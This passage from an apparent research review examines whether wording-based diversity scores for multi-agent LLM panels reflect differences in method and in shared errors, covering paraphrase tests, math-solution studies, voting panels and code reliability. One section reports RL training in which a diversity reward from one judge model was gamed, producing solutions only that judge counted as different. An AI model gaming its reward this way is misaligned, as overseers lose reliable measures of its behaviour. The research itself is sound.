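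Prompts that ask for a style can break the link between wording and errors. Suppose a developer tests many panels with plain prompts on questions with known answers, and finds that phi is 0.05 lower for every 0.01 increase in embedding dispersion. The developer then adds personas, and dispersion rises from 0.06 to 0.09. Based on the earlier relationship, the developer would expect phi to fall by 0.15. But if the personas change only tone and layout, phi will not fall, because the relationship held among the original panels only when wording and reasoning varied together.

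A prompt that assigns a method is more likely to change the errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each of five agents, built on different models, its own template for breaking an estimate into parts. The team's error was 4.6% lower than when the same models shared one prompt, and the part of the error shared across runs also shrank. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several kinds of prompt, so the result is only suggestive.

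Choosing prompts by their text scores can further weaken the link between those scores and correctness correlation. An instruction to write as a poet or use bullet points can change most of the words in a response, while a new solution method may leave many of them the same. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring prompts will therefore tend to pick ones that change style, whether or not they change which questions the agents get wrong.

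## Experiments that change the wording and keep the meaning or method

Researchers can test how closely a diversity score follows wording by building sets of texts whose wording and content they control separately. They have done this with short replies, everyday sentences and solutions to mathematics problems.

### Five different replies, or one reply in five wordings

In 2020, Tevet and Berant proposed a general test for diversity scores, in which one varies a known property of a set of texts and checks whether the score changes with it. Their three writing tasks were ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a sentence from its first three words.

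In the content test, crowd workers wrote five responses to each prompt, as different as possible in content and structure. They then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. This produced 100 varied sets and 100 rephrased sets for each task. Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the kind of set. A positive value means varied sets tended to score higher than rephrased ones. Sentence-BERT is an encoder trained to compare sentences, and its score here is based on the average cosine similarity between responses.

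| | Story endings | Replies | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distinct-n** | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| **Sentence-BERT** | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| **Human ratings** | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

With equal numbers of varied and rephrased sets, a score without ties could reach a correlation of at most 0.87, even if it ranked every varied set above every rephrased one. The human ratings of story endings came close to that maximum. Distinct-n did much worse. With the best possible cut-off, it sorted 67% of the reply sets correctly, compared with 79% for Sentence-BERT, 81% for people and 50% for guessing.

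Distinct-n did much better when Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature instead. They had language models write sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Distinct-n's correlation with temperature was 0.76 for story endings, 0.89 for replies and 0.91 for sentence completions. For the same three tasks, the correlations were 0.65, 0.80 and 0.74 for Sentence-BERT and 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79 for human ratings. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text.

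That conclusion depends partly on how the workers were questioned. When workers compared two sets and chose the more diverse one, their judgements followed the difference in temperature about as well as distinct-n did, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.89. People can therefore see the effect of temperature, although they may be noticing changes in form. The small models also often wrote ungrammatical text at high temperatures. Still, the two tests together show that distinct-n can follow temperature closely while only weakly indicating whether the responses differ in content.

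Even the weak correlations in the content test may partly reflect wording, because people who say different things usually use different words. Workers who rated only the form of the sets still tended to give higher ratings to those with varied content. To remove this link between wording and content, Tevet and Berant collected McDiv, a larger dataset of 6,000 sets, and selected 3,000 of them. They sorted the sets by distinct-n, divided the list into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of varied and rephrased sets from each group. In this subset, a high distinct-n no longer indicates varied content, so its correlation with content diversity is about zero by design.

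Sentence-BERT was less accurate on the subset but still useful. Its correlations fell from 0.75 to 0.63 for story endings, from 0.68 to 0.53 for replies and from 0.80 to 0.73 for sentence completions. People reached 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84 on a sample of these sets. An embedding score can therefore detect differences in content that distinct-n misses.

The differences in this test were large, though, as in the replies about the first 20 minutes, while two agents' answers may differ only in a number or a negation. The prompts also had no right answers, so there were no errors to examine.

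### Paraphrases and nonsense in commonsense sentences

In 2025, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* applied a similar test to text from newer models. GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B each wrote four everyday sentences containing a given group of words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch". The researchers then made less diverse sets by replacing one or two sentences with paraphrases of the others. They also made low-quality sets, some nonsensical and some with shuffled words.

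GPT-4o rated the diversity of every set from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a diversity score as correct on a pair of sets if it ranked the two sets in the same order as GPT-4o did. In a check on 70 pairs, five people with linguistic training agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average.

Over all pairs, self-BLEU-3 was correct 48% to 53% of the time, depending on which model had written the sentences, so it did about as well as guessing. A Vendi Score computed from embeddings, with order 0.5, was correct 73% to 81% of the time. But the results for GPT-4-turbo's sentences show that self-BLEU's accuracy depended heavily on their quality:

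| | Coherent sentences | Nonsensical or shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-BLEU-3** | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| **Distinct-4** | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| **Vendi Score from embeddings** | 80.2% | 81.1% |

On coherent sentences, the embedding score beat self-BLEU by only 4 to 10 percentage points across the three models. On another task, explaining why a statement is absurd, the two were practically equal, at 77.4% and 77.3%. Self-BLEU's poor overall result therefore came mainly from the low-quality sets. GPT-4o was instructed that diversity should not come at the expense of common sense, so a score that increases with unusual word sequences was likely to differ from its judgments on those sets.

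The instructions also told GPT-4o to treat shared wording as a sign of redundancy, so its ratings reflect both wording and content. This may have helped the word-based scores.

Self-BLEU can still fail on ordinary paraphrases. In one example, the sentences in the first set describe different situations, including a couple who go for a walk without their dog. The sentences in the second set mostly rearrange the statement that a couple walk their dog in the park. Self-BLEU ranks the paraphrases as more diverse, since one minus self-BLEU-3 is 0.486 for the first set and 0.593 for the second. The embedding Vendi Score ranks the sets correctly, with 2.69 for the first and 1.92 for the second.

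### Rewriting a mathematical solution

For a panel of agents solving problems, a developer may care less about what the responses describe than about how the agents reached their answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, call this approach-level diversity and define it for correct solutions to the same mathematics problem. Two solutions use different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

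- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way they set up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical geometry

One of their examples is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides of 9, 12 and 15. The model Qwen3-8B wrote six solutions with the right answer. All six first use the same theorem to divide the side of length 9 into parts of 5 and 4. Four then use a formula for the bisector's length, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. The solutions share much of their text even where their methods differ. Two of the six also put the right angle at the wrong corner, but no later step depends on it.

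Lee and colleagues chose 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems for people to label. Each problem had two pairs that shared an approach and two that didn't. Seventeen people with degrees in engineering-related fields did the labelling, two for each pair. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, and Lee and colleagues settled the rest. Agreement was 91% for algebra problems but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, so whether two solutions share an approach is partly a matter of judgement.

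They compared these labels with two measures of distance between solutions, one based on shared bigrams and the other on the cosine between embeddings. Both measures sometimes placed solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. Lee and colleagues identified two causes.

One cause is what the paper calls scaffolding, the text that correct solutions tend to share whatever their method, such as the restated conditions, common first steps and the format of the answer. The paper measures this overlap by finding, for each word in a solution, the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it, then averaging these shares over all the words. On problems with more than the median overlap of 61.2%, both distances were much worse at separating the two kinds of pair.

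The other cause is paraphrasing. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions at two levels while keeping the approach:

- The lighter rewrites changed local wording or notation, for example turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0.
- The heavier rewrites also changed the overall presentation, for example from compact to verbose.

Even the lighter rewrites put same-approach pairs further apart than different-approach pairs in their original wording. The heavier rewrites added little to this effect. Under either distance, a panel with personas could also look more diverse than repeated runs of one plain prompt while using fewer methods.

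### Detecting one more approach

To test more scores on more solutions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions into groups by approach. This judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed on only two of the 64 pairs that both annotators had labeled the same, but on ten of the 16 disputed pairs. The judge is therefore reliable mainly when the difference is clear.

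The experiment used 469 problems that a small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve in at least three ways. Each comparison used two sets of four correct solutions, with one set covering one more approach than the other. The experiment measured how often a score was higher for the set with more approaches. Guessing would be right half the time.

The test has three tiers of difficulty. The last column shows how many of the six possible pairs within each set combine two different approaches:

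| Tier | Approaches in the two sets | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 and 2 | 0 and 4 |
| **2** | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| **3** | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 |

Lee and colleagues tested bigram distance, self-BLEU, embedding distance and two scores designed for mathematics. Distinct-Equations is the share of equations in a set that are distinct. Reasoning Path Divergence uses a language model to break each solution into steps, then measures how far each step's embedding is from the closest one in the other solution.

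All five scores did well in tier 1, where one set used a single approach, but their accuracy fell substantially in tiers 2 and 3. The same pattern held for solutions from three different models, for harder problems from mathematics olympiads, and for four other encoders, including two specialised in code.

The test's design explains part of this fall. The more varied set has four additional different-approach pairs in tier 1 but only one in tiers 2 and 3, so an average over pairs changes much less in the later tiers, even if the underlying distance is equally sensitive to approach in all three. The results show that the scores contain some information about approach, but usually too little to detect one more method in a set that already has several.

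Lee and colleagues also compared single pairs of solutions, which removes the effect of averaging. Embedding distance was the least accurate of the three scores they tested this way, for all three models. Bigram distance was the most accurate for two of the models, and Reasoning Path Divergence did no better than bigram distance despite its extra processing. On short replies, by contrast, embeddings were clearly better than word counts. A more sophisticated score is not always better at detecting a change of method.

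### Rewarding diversity during training

Lee and colleagues also examined what happens when developers optimise a diversity score during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training in which a model attempts problems with known answers and receives a reward for each correct solution. This training often makes the model's solutions more alike, so some developers add a reward for diversity. The study covers three such rewards:

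- DQO rewards a group of solutions whose embeddings point in different directions.
- DIVER's text reward gives each correct solution a bonus for having a low BLEU overlap with the model's other attempts.
- DIVER's equation reward gives a bonus for equations that appear in none of the other attempts.

The outcome measure is an estimate of how many different approaches would appear among 16 correct solutions to the same problem. It depends on how often the model uses each approach. If 60 of 64 correct solutions use one approach and four use another, a random sample of 16 includes the rarer approach 69% of the time, so the expected number of approaches is 1.69.

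The next table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 after 100 training steps. Accuracy is the share of single attempts that solved an olympiad problem from the OlympiadBench collection.

| Reward | 3B accuracy | 3B approaches | 7B accuracy | 7B approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (base model)** | 15.2% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
| **Correctness only** | 27.8% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 1.76 |
| **Correctness and embedding diversity** | 26.5% | 1.85 | 31.9% | 1.51 |
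| **Correctness and text diversity** | 28.2% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 1.52 |
| **Correctness and equation diversity** | 29.3% | 1.88 | 39.4% | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the smaller model's training three times, the average number of approaches was between 1.61 and 1.75 with a diversity reward and 1.71 without one. The diversity rewards did not prevent this drop, but they did not clearly make it worse. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also found fewer approaches in all the trained models than in the base model.

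Meanwhile, DIVER kept its text and equation scores up. To find out why, Lee and colleagues divided the average text distance into two parts:

average distance = α × distance within approaches + (1 − α) × distance between approaches

Here α is the share of solution pairs that use the same approach. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the rise in text diversity came from greater distances between solutions with the same approach.

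This percentage depends partly on how common same-approach pairs were. If 80% of pairs shared an approach and all pairs moved apart by the same amount, same-approach pairs would account for 80% of the increase. The percentage therefore doesn't show that these pairs moved apart faster than others, only that most of the increase came from writing the same methods in more varied ways. The equation score is clearer evidence of this more varied writing, because it rose sharply among solutions with the same approach and stayed fairly stable in sets that mixed two approaches.

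Lee and colleagues then rewarded approach-level diversity directly. During training, a Qwen3.5 model sorted each set of correct solutions into groups by approach. In one version, each solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n. Eight correct solutions would receive a total bonus of about 2.8 if they all used the same approach, 4 if they were split evenly between two approaches, and 8 if each used a different one.

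This reward also failed. The number of approaches fell by 18% (from 2.03 to 1.66) according to the Qwen judge used in training, and by 38% (from 2.30 to 1.43) according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. The final GPT-5.2 figure is lower than the 1.79 reached with no diversity reward. Training had favoured solutions that only the Qwen judge counted as different. Two other versions of the reward had similar results.

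The experiment with the judge used a single 3B model, so larger models may respond differently. Training also optimizes a score more strongly than a developer does by comparing a few prompts. Still, the results are a reason not to choose prompts by one model's diversity ratings and then use the same model to confirm that the chosen panel is diverse.

### Different methods and different mistakes

The ranking and training experiments compare only correct solutions. This keeps accuracy from affecting the comparison, but every solution to a problem then has the same conclusion. The experiments can measure how well scores detect a method, but not whether agents with different methods fail on different questions.

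Lee and colleagues kept the wrong answers in another experiment, which tested majority voting. A model wrote solutions according to plans supplied by GPT-5.2, each with a different approach. Every vote had 16 solutions, which all followed one plan or were divided equally among two or four:

| Model | One approach | Two approaches | Four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
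| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |

By design, a single solution had the same expected accuracy in all three columns, so the gain came from the way right and wrong answers were combined. If all 16 solutions follow one plan and the model carries it out badly, all 16 may fail. With four plans, only four solutions follow the one it carries out badly.

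This is good evidence that assigning different methods to runs of one model can make a vote more accurate. The size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary use, because the experiment used only problems with several workable approaches. When GPT-4o-mini devised its own plans, its accuracy rose by less, from 67.4% with one approach to 69.8% with four. Plain sampling may already mix several approaches, so the gain over an ordinary panel could be smaller than the gain over a panel restricted to one plan. The experiment did not test whether distinct-n or embedding dispersion could identify the better panels.

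In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in a single response. One version was trained on examples that used three different approaches. The other was trained on examples that used one approach in three formats: numbered steps, compact equations and detailed prose. On OlympiadBench, the average accuracy of the solutions was 67.6% for the approach version and 55.5% for the format version. The approach version produced at least one correct solution on 69.8% of problems, compared with 65.8% for the format version.

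On problems with at least one correct solution, an average of 2.9 of the three solutions were correct for the approach version, compared with 2.5 for the format version. Assuming the three solutions were equally accurate, the average correlation in correctness between them was 0.90 to 0.95 for the approach version and 0.58 to 0.79 for the format version. The approach version, which was trained to vary its method, was more accurate, but its errors were also more strongly correlated.

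A likely reason is that the model wrote all three solutions in one response, so the first answer could influence the others. Agents that run separately do not have this problem. Still, the result shows that a model trained to vary its methods can produce solutions that nearly always fail together.

The benefit also depended on whether the model could carry out the alternative methods. On problems where it could, the approach version's accuracy was 11.7 points higher than the format version's. On 30 problems where the alternative methods appeared to be beyond the model, the difference was 3.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Assigning an agent an unfamiliar method may therefore do little to help the panel.

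### Agreement between scores in creative tasks

Text scores look more useful in a November 2026 study of mostly creative tasks. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, searched for sets of system prompts, or standing instructions, that make one model respond in different ways. They also checked whether three kinds of diversity score supported the same conclusions:

- A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each set of ten responses from 1 to 5.
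- An embedding score measured the mean pairwise cosine distance.
- An n-gram score measured how much of each response lay outside any sequence of 5 to 12 words shared with the others.

The comparison covered 5,809 sets of responses from 60 conditions, which combined three models, four datasets and five ways of generating responses. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores. The last column compares only sets written for the same task prompt.

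| Scores compared | Averages for the 60 conditions | Individual sets | Sets for the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge and embeddings** | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| **Judge and n-grams** | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| **Embeddings and n-grams** | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The scores agreed moderately well on which conditions were more diverse. When ranking the five methods for one model and dataset, any two scores put roughly four out of five pairs in the same order. Chen and colleagues conclude that comparisons between methods hold whichever kind of score one uses. The judge agreed less with the other scores on individual sets, particularly the n-gram score.

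The drop was much larger for novelty, which measures how far a response is from the model's usual ones. The correlations between novelty scores were 0.66 to 0.80 across individual responses, but only 0.32 to 0.38 among ten responses to the same prompt. Most of the agreement was about which prompts and methods produced novel responses, rather than which response in a set was most novel.

Random variation does not explain the disagreements. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts into halves and recalculated every score, the results from the two halves had correlations of at least 0.97. The three scores were instead measuring slightly different things. For example, the n-gram score was already near its maximum for sets that the judge rated 2 or 3, while the embedding score kept rising up to a rating of 5.

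These findings are compatible with the results on mathematical solutions. The methods in this study differed greatly, with average judge ratings of 1.92 for plain sampling and 3.43 for the optimised prompts, so even a rough score could often distinguish them. The scores in the mathematics study also did well when the contrast was large. In creative writing, new ideas usually come with new words, so wording is a better guide to content than it is for solutions that share a problem's notation and first steps.

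The judge's ratings are also an uncertain standard for diversity. When Chen and colleagues had five models rate the same 95 sets, the models' agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the ratings were not compared with human judgements. Agreement between the three kinds of score therefore supports using them to compare creative methods, but it does not show that any of them matches what readers would consider diverse.

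Creative Math, one of the four datasets, consists of mathematics problems. For Llama 3.1 8B on this dataset, the embedding score was higher for the optimised prompts than for plain sampling, but the judge rated them slightly less diverse, at 2.53 against 2.64. In the other eleven combinations of model and dataset, the embedding score and the judge's rating were both higher for the optimised prompts.

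## What the scores show when applied to groups of agents

Several research groups have computed these scores for working panels of agents and compared them with the panels' accuracy. Yang, Qu and colleagues report the most favourable results in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They found that panels with a higher K*, their name for a Vendi Score computed from embeddings, were often more accurate, and that two varied agents could match sixteen identical ones. K* can be computed without an answer key, so it would be useful where known answers are scarce if it reliably tracked accuracy.

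### Two varied agents against sixteen identical ones

Yang and colleagues built panels of 2 to 16 agents from three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The panels took seven tests covering arithmetic, logic, science, medicine and common sense, and either voted once or debated for four rounds. In the simplest panels, all the agents shared a model and a prompt. In others, each agent had a persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician, or the panel mixed the three models, or both.

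The table gives the results for voting. The first two rows are averages over separate panels for each model.

| Panel | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy with that many | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One model, one prompt** | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| **One model, personas** | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| **Mixed models, one prompt** | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| **Mixed models, personas** | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

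The two agents that matched sixteen differed in both model and persona. When all the agents shared a model, personas raised the best accuracy by an average of only half a point, compared with 4 to 9 points in mixed panels, depending on the panel's size. The effect in single-model panels also varied a lot between models. On the Formal Logic test, personas raised the accuracy of Qwen's votes by 6 to 12 points, but changed Mistral's by between −1 and +5.

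The two-agent result is also weak evidence about whether agents correct one another. If a coin toss decides the vote when two agents disagree, the vote's expected accuracy is the average of the two agents' accuracies, whatever the correlation between their errors. If the tie-break always favours one agent, the vote is exactly as accurate as that agent. Unless the tie-break tends to pick right answers, two agents can beat sixteen by voting only if at least one of the two is more accurate than the larger panel.

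For ARC, a test made up of school science questions, Yang and colleagues report K* and accuracy side by side. These are again the results for voting:

| Panel | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **One model, one prompt** | 1.201 | 81.3% |
| **One model, personas** | 1.349 | 81.5% |
| **Mixed models, one prompt** | 1.245 | 83.8% |
| **Mixed models, personas** | 1.521 | 87.5% |

The panel with the highest K* was also the most accurate. But personas alone raised K* more than three times as much as mixing models did, while improving accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for mixing models. A developer who chose between these two panels by K* would have picked the less accurate one. When the panels debated instead, personas again raised K* by about 0.15, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

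### Other explanations for the link between K* and accuracy

Across all the tests and panels, the correlation between K* and accuracy was 0.39. Yang and colleagues shuffled the data 1,000 times and found that chance would almost never produce a correlation this high. In their regression, the number of agents and the type of panel, which a developer already knows, explained 6.2% of the variation in accuracy. Adding K* raised this to 20.9%.

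This regression does not control for which test the panel took. Mixed panels were right about 90% of the time on the arithmetic test and about 50% on Formal Logic, so much of the variation in accuracy is between tests. If agents happen to write more varied text on the easier tests, K* will correlate with accuracy even if it does not predict which panels do better on the same questions. Yang and colleagues report that the relationship is strong on reasoning tests and weak on knowledge tests. But on a single test, the panels with the highest K* also tend to mix models.

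The regression also leaves out the individual agents' accuracy. Kim found that even when a diversity measure is built from records of right and wrong answers, much of its link with voting gains can come from the members' accuracy. Prompts can change accuracy directly. In a supplementary experiment on Formal Logic, identical GPT-5-mini agents scored between 0% and 6%, while agents with varied prompts scored between 35% and 55%. Guessing on this four-option test would give 25%, so the plain prompt had probably failed to produce answers in a readable form. The varied prompts may have fixed that problem without making the agents' errors any less correlated.

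Mixing models could improve accuracy simply by adding a better model. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared mixed panels with the best single-model panel of the same size on Formal Logic, using personas in both. When the agents debated, the mixed panels were up to 14.3 percentage points more accurate. When they voted, the difference was much smaller, ranging from −1.6 to +4.0 points, or at most five of the 126 questions.

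The best predictor of accuracy in the study was K* computed only for the agents that had answered correctly. It raised the explained variation to 39.3%, and Yang and colleagues conclude that varied correct reasoning drives performance. But this version requires the answer key, and it grows with the number of correct agents. Suppose every pair among eight agents has a cosine similarity of 0.9. If six agents are right and two are wrong, K* is 1.52 for the right ones and 1.22 for the wrong ones, although the two groups are equally varied. If four are right and four are wrong, K* is 1.42 for both groups. A more accurate panel will therefore tend to score higher on this measure even if the reasoning of its correct agents is no more varied.

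K* also depended on the encoder. With a second encoder, its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.23. The two encoders agreed closely on how to rank panels of the same type on the same test, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But those panels differed only in size and in whether they voted or debated, and K* tends to rise with size regardless of the encoder.

Yang and colleagues do not claim that every increase in K* is useful. In their theory, another source of evidence helps only if it supplies something the others lack. They acknowledge that K* measures variety of meaning rather than of relevant information, and they warn against adding diversity indiscriminately, for instance by raising the temperature until the agents make more errors. Their results support mixing models and trying out personas, but give much weaker support for using K* to decide whether the personas worked.

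### Three roles on 100 arithmetic problems

Patel studied the case where all the agents share a model. Three runs of Qwen2.5-14B took the roles of a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert, and worked on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each agent wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning.
2. An encoder turned each text into a vector. The mean cosine between agents was 0.888 and the effective rank was 2.17 out of 3.
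3. Each agent read up to 300 characters of the others' reasoning and gave its answer.
4. The agents voted, and each vote's weight was proportional to 1 minus the agent's mean cosine with the other two.

Patel interprets the high cosine as "representational collapse", meaning that the agents supply nearly duplicate evidence. In one version of the procedure, Patel removed the overlap by subtracting from each vector whatever it shared with the earlier ones. All the cosines then become 0 and the effective rank becomes 3, by construction. The table compares this version with weights from the original vectors, with a single agent, and with a plain vote among five runs:

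| | First run | Second run | Other encoder (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| **Plain vote of five** | 84% | 85% | 86% |
| **Weights from original vectors** | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| **Weights from separated vectors** | 83% | 84% | 80% |

Raising the effective rank to its maximum did not improve accuracy. In the first run, accuracy was 4 points lower with the separated vectors than with the original ones, but in the second the gap was 1 point. Patel found that repeating the same experiment could change a method's accuracy by 1 to 3 points, so the difference may be noise.

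The weights also had little influence on the votes. Let d₁₂, d₁₃ and d₂₃ be the cosine distances between the three agents. Agent 1's weight is proportional to (d₁₂ + d₁₃)/2, while the weights of agents 2 and 3 add up to (d₁₂ + d₁₃)/2 + d₂₃. Two agents that agree therefore always outweigh the third, unless their vectors are identical. The weights can decide the result only when all three answers differ. With separated vectors, all the weights are equal and the procedure becomes an ordinary majority vote. The experiment was a weak test of whether more distant agents deserve more influence.

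The second encoder raised the mean cosine to 0.908 and lowered the effective rank to 2.09. Accuracy with the original vectors fell from 87% in the first run to 80%. Patel attributes the drop to the encoder, which left the weights nearly equal. But the smaller sample and chance could account for much of it, because equal weights had given 83% and 84% with the first encoder, and one answer in 50 changes accuracy by two percentage points. The change in the diversity score is more certain, since it appears with the same model and the same roles.

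Patel did not measure whether the agents' correctness was correlated. The cosine of 0.888 also cannot show how much the roles contributed, because it was not compared with repeated runs of one plain prompt. The accuracy figures are better evidence about shared errors. If three agents were each right 82% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 91% of the time. The equal-weight votes reached only 83% and 84%, which suggests that the agents shared most of their errors, although reading one another's reasoning may have added to the overlap. Before relying on an encoder, Patel recommends checking on a separate sample whether embedding distance correlates with disagreement between answers.

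### Structure and failures in model-written programs

Form is easier to compare with failure in computer programs, because researchers can run each program on many inputs and record where it fails. Nogueira and colleagues measured both for the same code. They measured form with CodeBLEU, which combines the overlap of word sequences with comparisons of how statements nest and how data passes between variables. The last two comparisons make up 80% of the score, so CodeBLEU depends less on surface wording than self-BLEU does.

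The measure of shared failures compares the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected if they failed independently. For example, if each program fails 4 of 10 tests, the expected number of shared failures is 1.6. If both fail the same four tests, the result is three standard deviations above the expected number. The average over all pairs was 2.04 standard deviations above the expected number on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values.

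They then formed groups of three or five programs and let the majority decide. Reliability, the share of problems on which a program passed every test, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were 0.43 and 0.44 of what independent failures would have given. The next table shows how the choice of model and prompt affected structure, failures and the gain from voting:

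| | Model | Prompting strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra structural similarity when two programs share it** | 0.21 (in C++) | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| **Extra shared failures, in standard deviations** | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| **Share of the possible gain, three programs, same** | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| **Share of the possible gain, three programs, mixed** | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Structure and failures varied together here because both depended much more on the model than on the prompt. Even a prompt asking for unconventional or creative solutions had little effect. Stronger models also tended to differ more from other models in both structure and failures. A developer using a structural score would have correctly concluded that a second model was worth more than a second prompt.

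The comparison between programming languages gave a different result. Python programs were the least alike in structure, with an average similarity of 0.41 compared with 0.58 for C++, mostly because their wording varied more. Yet two Python programs shared more failures than two programs in any other language, at 2.34 standard deviations. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that Python programmers, and models that write Python, rely on ready-made functions that leave fewer ways to go wrong. A developer who chose the language with the least similar program structures would have chosen the one with the most strongly shared failures.

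Even failures on different inputs can have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, which depends on how values are arranged on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most contained the same mistake: they used overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignored the arrangement. These programs failed on different tests because the mistake took slightly different forms.

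Using two models was also no better than using one good model. The most reliable pair reached 0.97, while the better model in that pair reached 0.98 alone. All of these problems came from programming contests, and the models did not include the largest available.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) found more benefit from temperature, one of the settings that developers vary within a single model. They collected programs from 14 models for three old contest problems. Where a model's temperature was adjustable, they grouped its programs with others generated at the same temperature. On two of the problems, higher temperatures reduced the overlap in failures. At a temperature of 1.5, when one program failed on an input, another from the same group also failed on it about 28% of the time for one problem and 21%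 for the other. For the third problem, the figure stayed near 87% at every temperature.

The groups combined several models, so the result does not isolate the effect of temperature on any one model. Higher temperatures could also reduce the number of usable programs, which for one problem fell from 3,723 at a temperature of 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. Almeida and colleagues analyzed failures and did not score the programs' text or structure, so their data do not show whether a diversity score would have distinguished the problems where temperature helped from the one where it didn't.

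### Vendi Scores for reasoning and for research ideas

A high Vendi Score can come from agents that go wrong in many ways. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) collected up to 32 solutions per mathematics problem from three families of models. They computed one Vendi Score from the words and word pairs in the solutions and another from embeddings. Both scores were higher for base models, which have learned only to continue text, than for versions trained further to follow instructions.

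When Choraria and colleagues scored right and wrong solutions separately, the base models' wrong solutions were more varied than their right ones, while the instruction-following models showed little difference. On ARC, however, Yang and colleagues had found that the correct agents had the higher diversity score. Group size may affect both comparisons, because the score rises with the number of items and a model that is usually wrong produces more wrong solutions than right ones. Varied wrong solutions could still help a vote if they end in different answers, but the Vendi Score of the reasoning does not show whether they do.

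Choraria and colleagues argue that a developer should measure how varied a model's solutions are before deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computing between making many separate attempts and improving a few promising ones. In their experiment, though, they divided the computing in the same way for every model and used the Vendi Scores only as a separate check that the models differed in variety. They expected improving attempts to suit the less varied models, and it did raise the success rate of all five models that had received further training. Among the base models, it lowered the success rate of two by 10% to 29% and raised that of the third by 4% to 7%. Success meant that at least one of 16 attempts was right, a criterion that rewards variety more than a majority vote does.

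In idea generation, variety can be the goal itself. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 research topics, with 50 separate discussions per topic, each ending in one proposal. Five experts judged which sets of proposals were more diverse. The Vendi Score matched their judgements in 87% of cases and mean pairwise cosine distance in 81%. Research proposals have no answer key, so there is no correctness correlation to estimate, and human judgement is an appropriate standard for the scores.

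The roles assigned to agents had a large effect on how varied a group's proposals were. Groups of agents playing early-career researchers with no leader produced proposals with a Vendi Score of 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. Assigning different personas therefore does not always make the output more varied, at least when the agents talk to one another. The experts' proposals were rated slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

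Chen, Tong and colleagues also divide the Vendi Score by the number of agents in a group. This ratio fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, which they interpret as growing redundancy among the agents. But the score measures variety among proposals, and each group writes one proposal regardless of its size. The ratio would therefore fall even if larger groups' proposals were just as varied as those of smaller groups, so it is not comparable to an effective number of independent voters.

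### How few studies measure both

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared panels of agents built on one model to see whether a text diversity score correlates with how strongly the agents' correctness is correlated. Yang et al. and Patel compare text scores with accuracy, which depends on much more than shared errors. Nogueira et al. measure structure and shared failures in the same programs, but their main evidence is a comparison of averages for models, languages and prompts.

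The closest test comes from Tieman and Markou, who compared 38 different models. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured distances between them in two ways, by embeddings and by compression. The compression distance between texts x and y is

(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

where C is the length after compression. If each text compresses to 100 bytes and the two together to 130, the distance is 0.30. Tieman and Markou then adjusted for what the same characters would give in random order, so that the measure reflects sequences and not just how often each character occurs.

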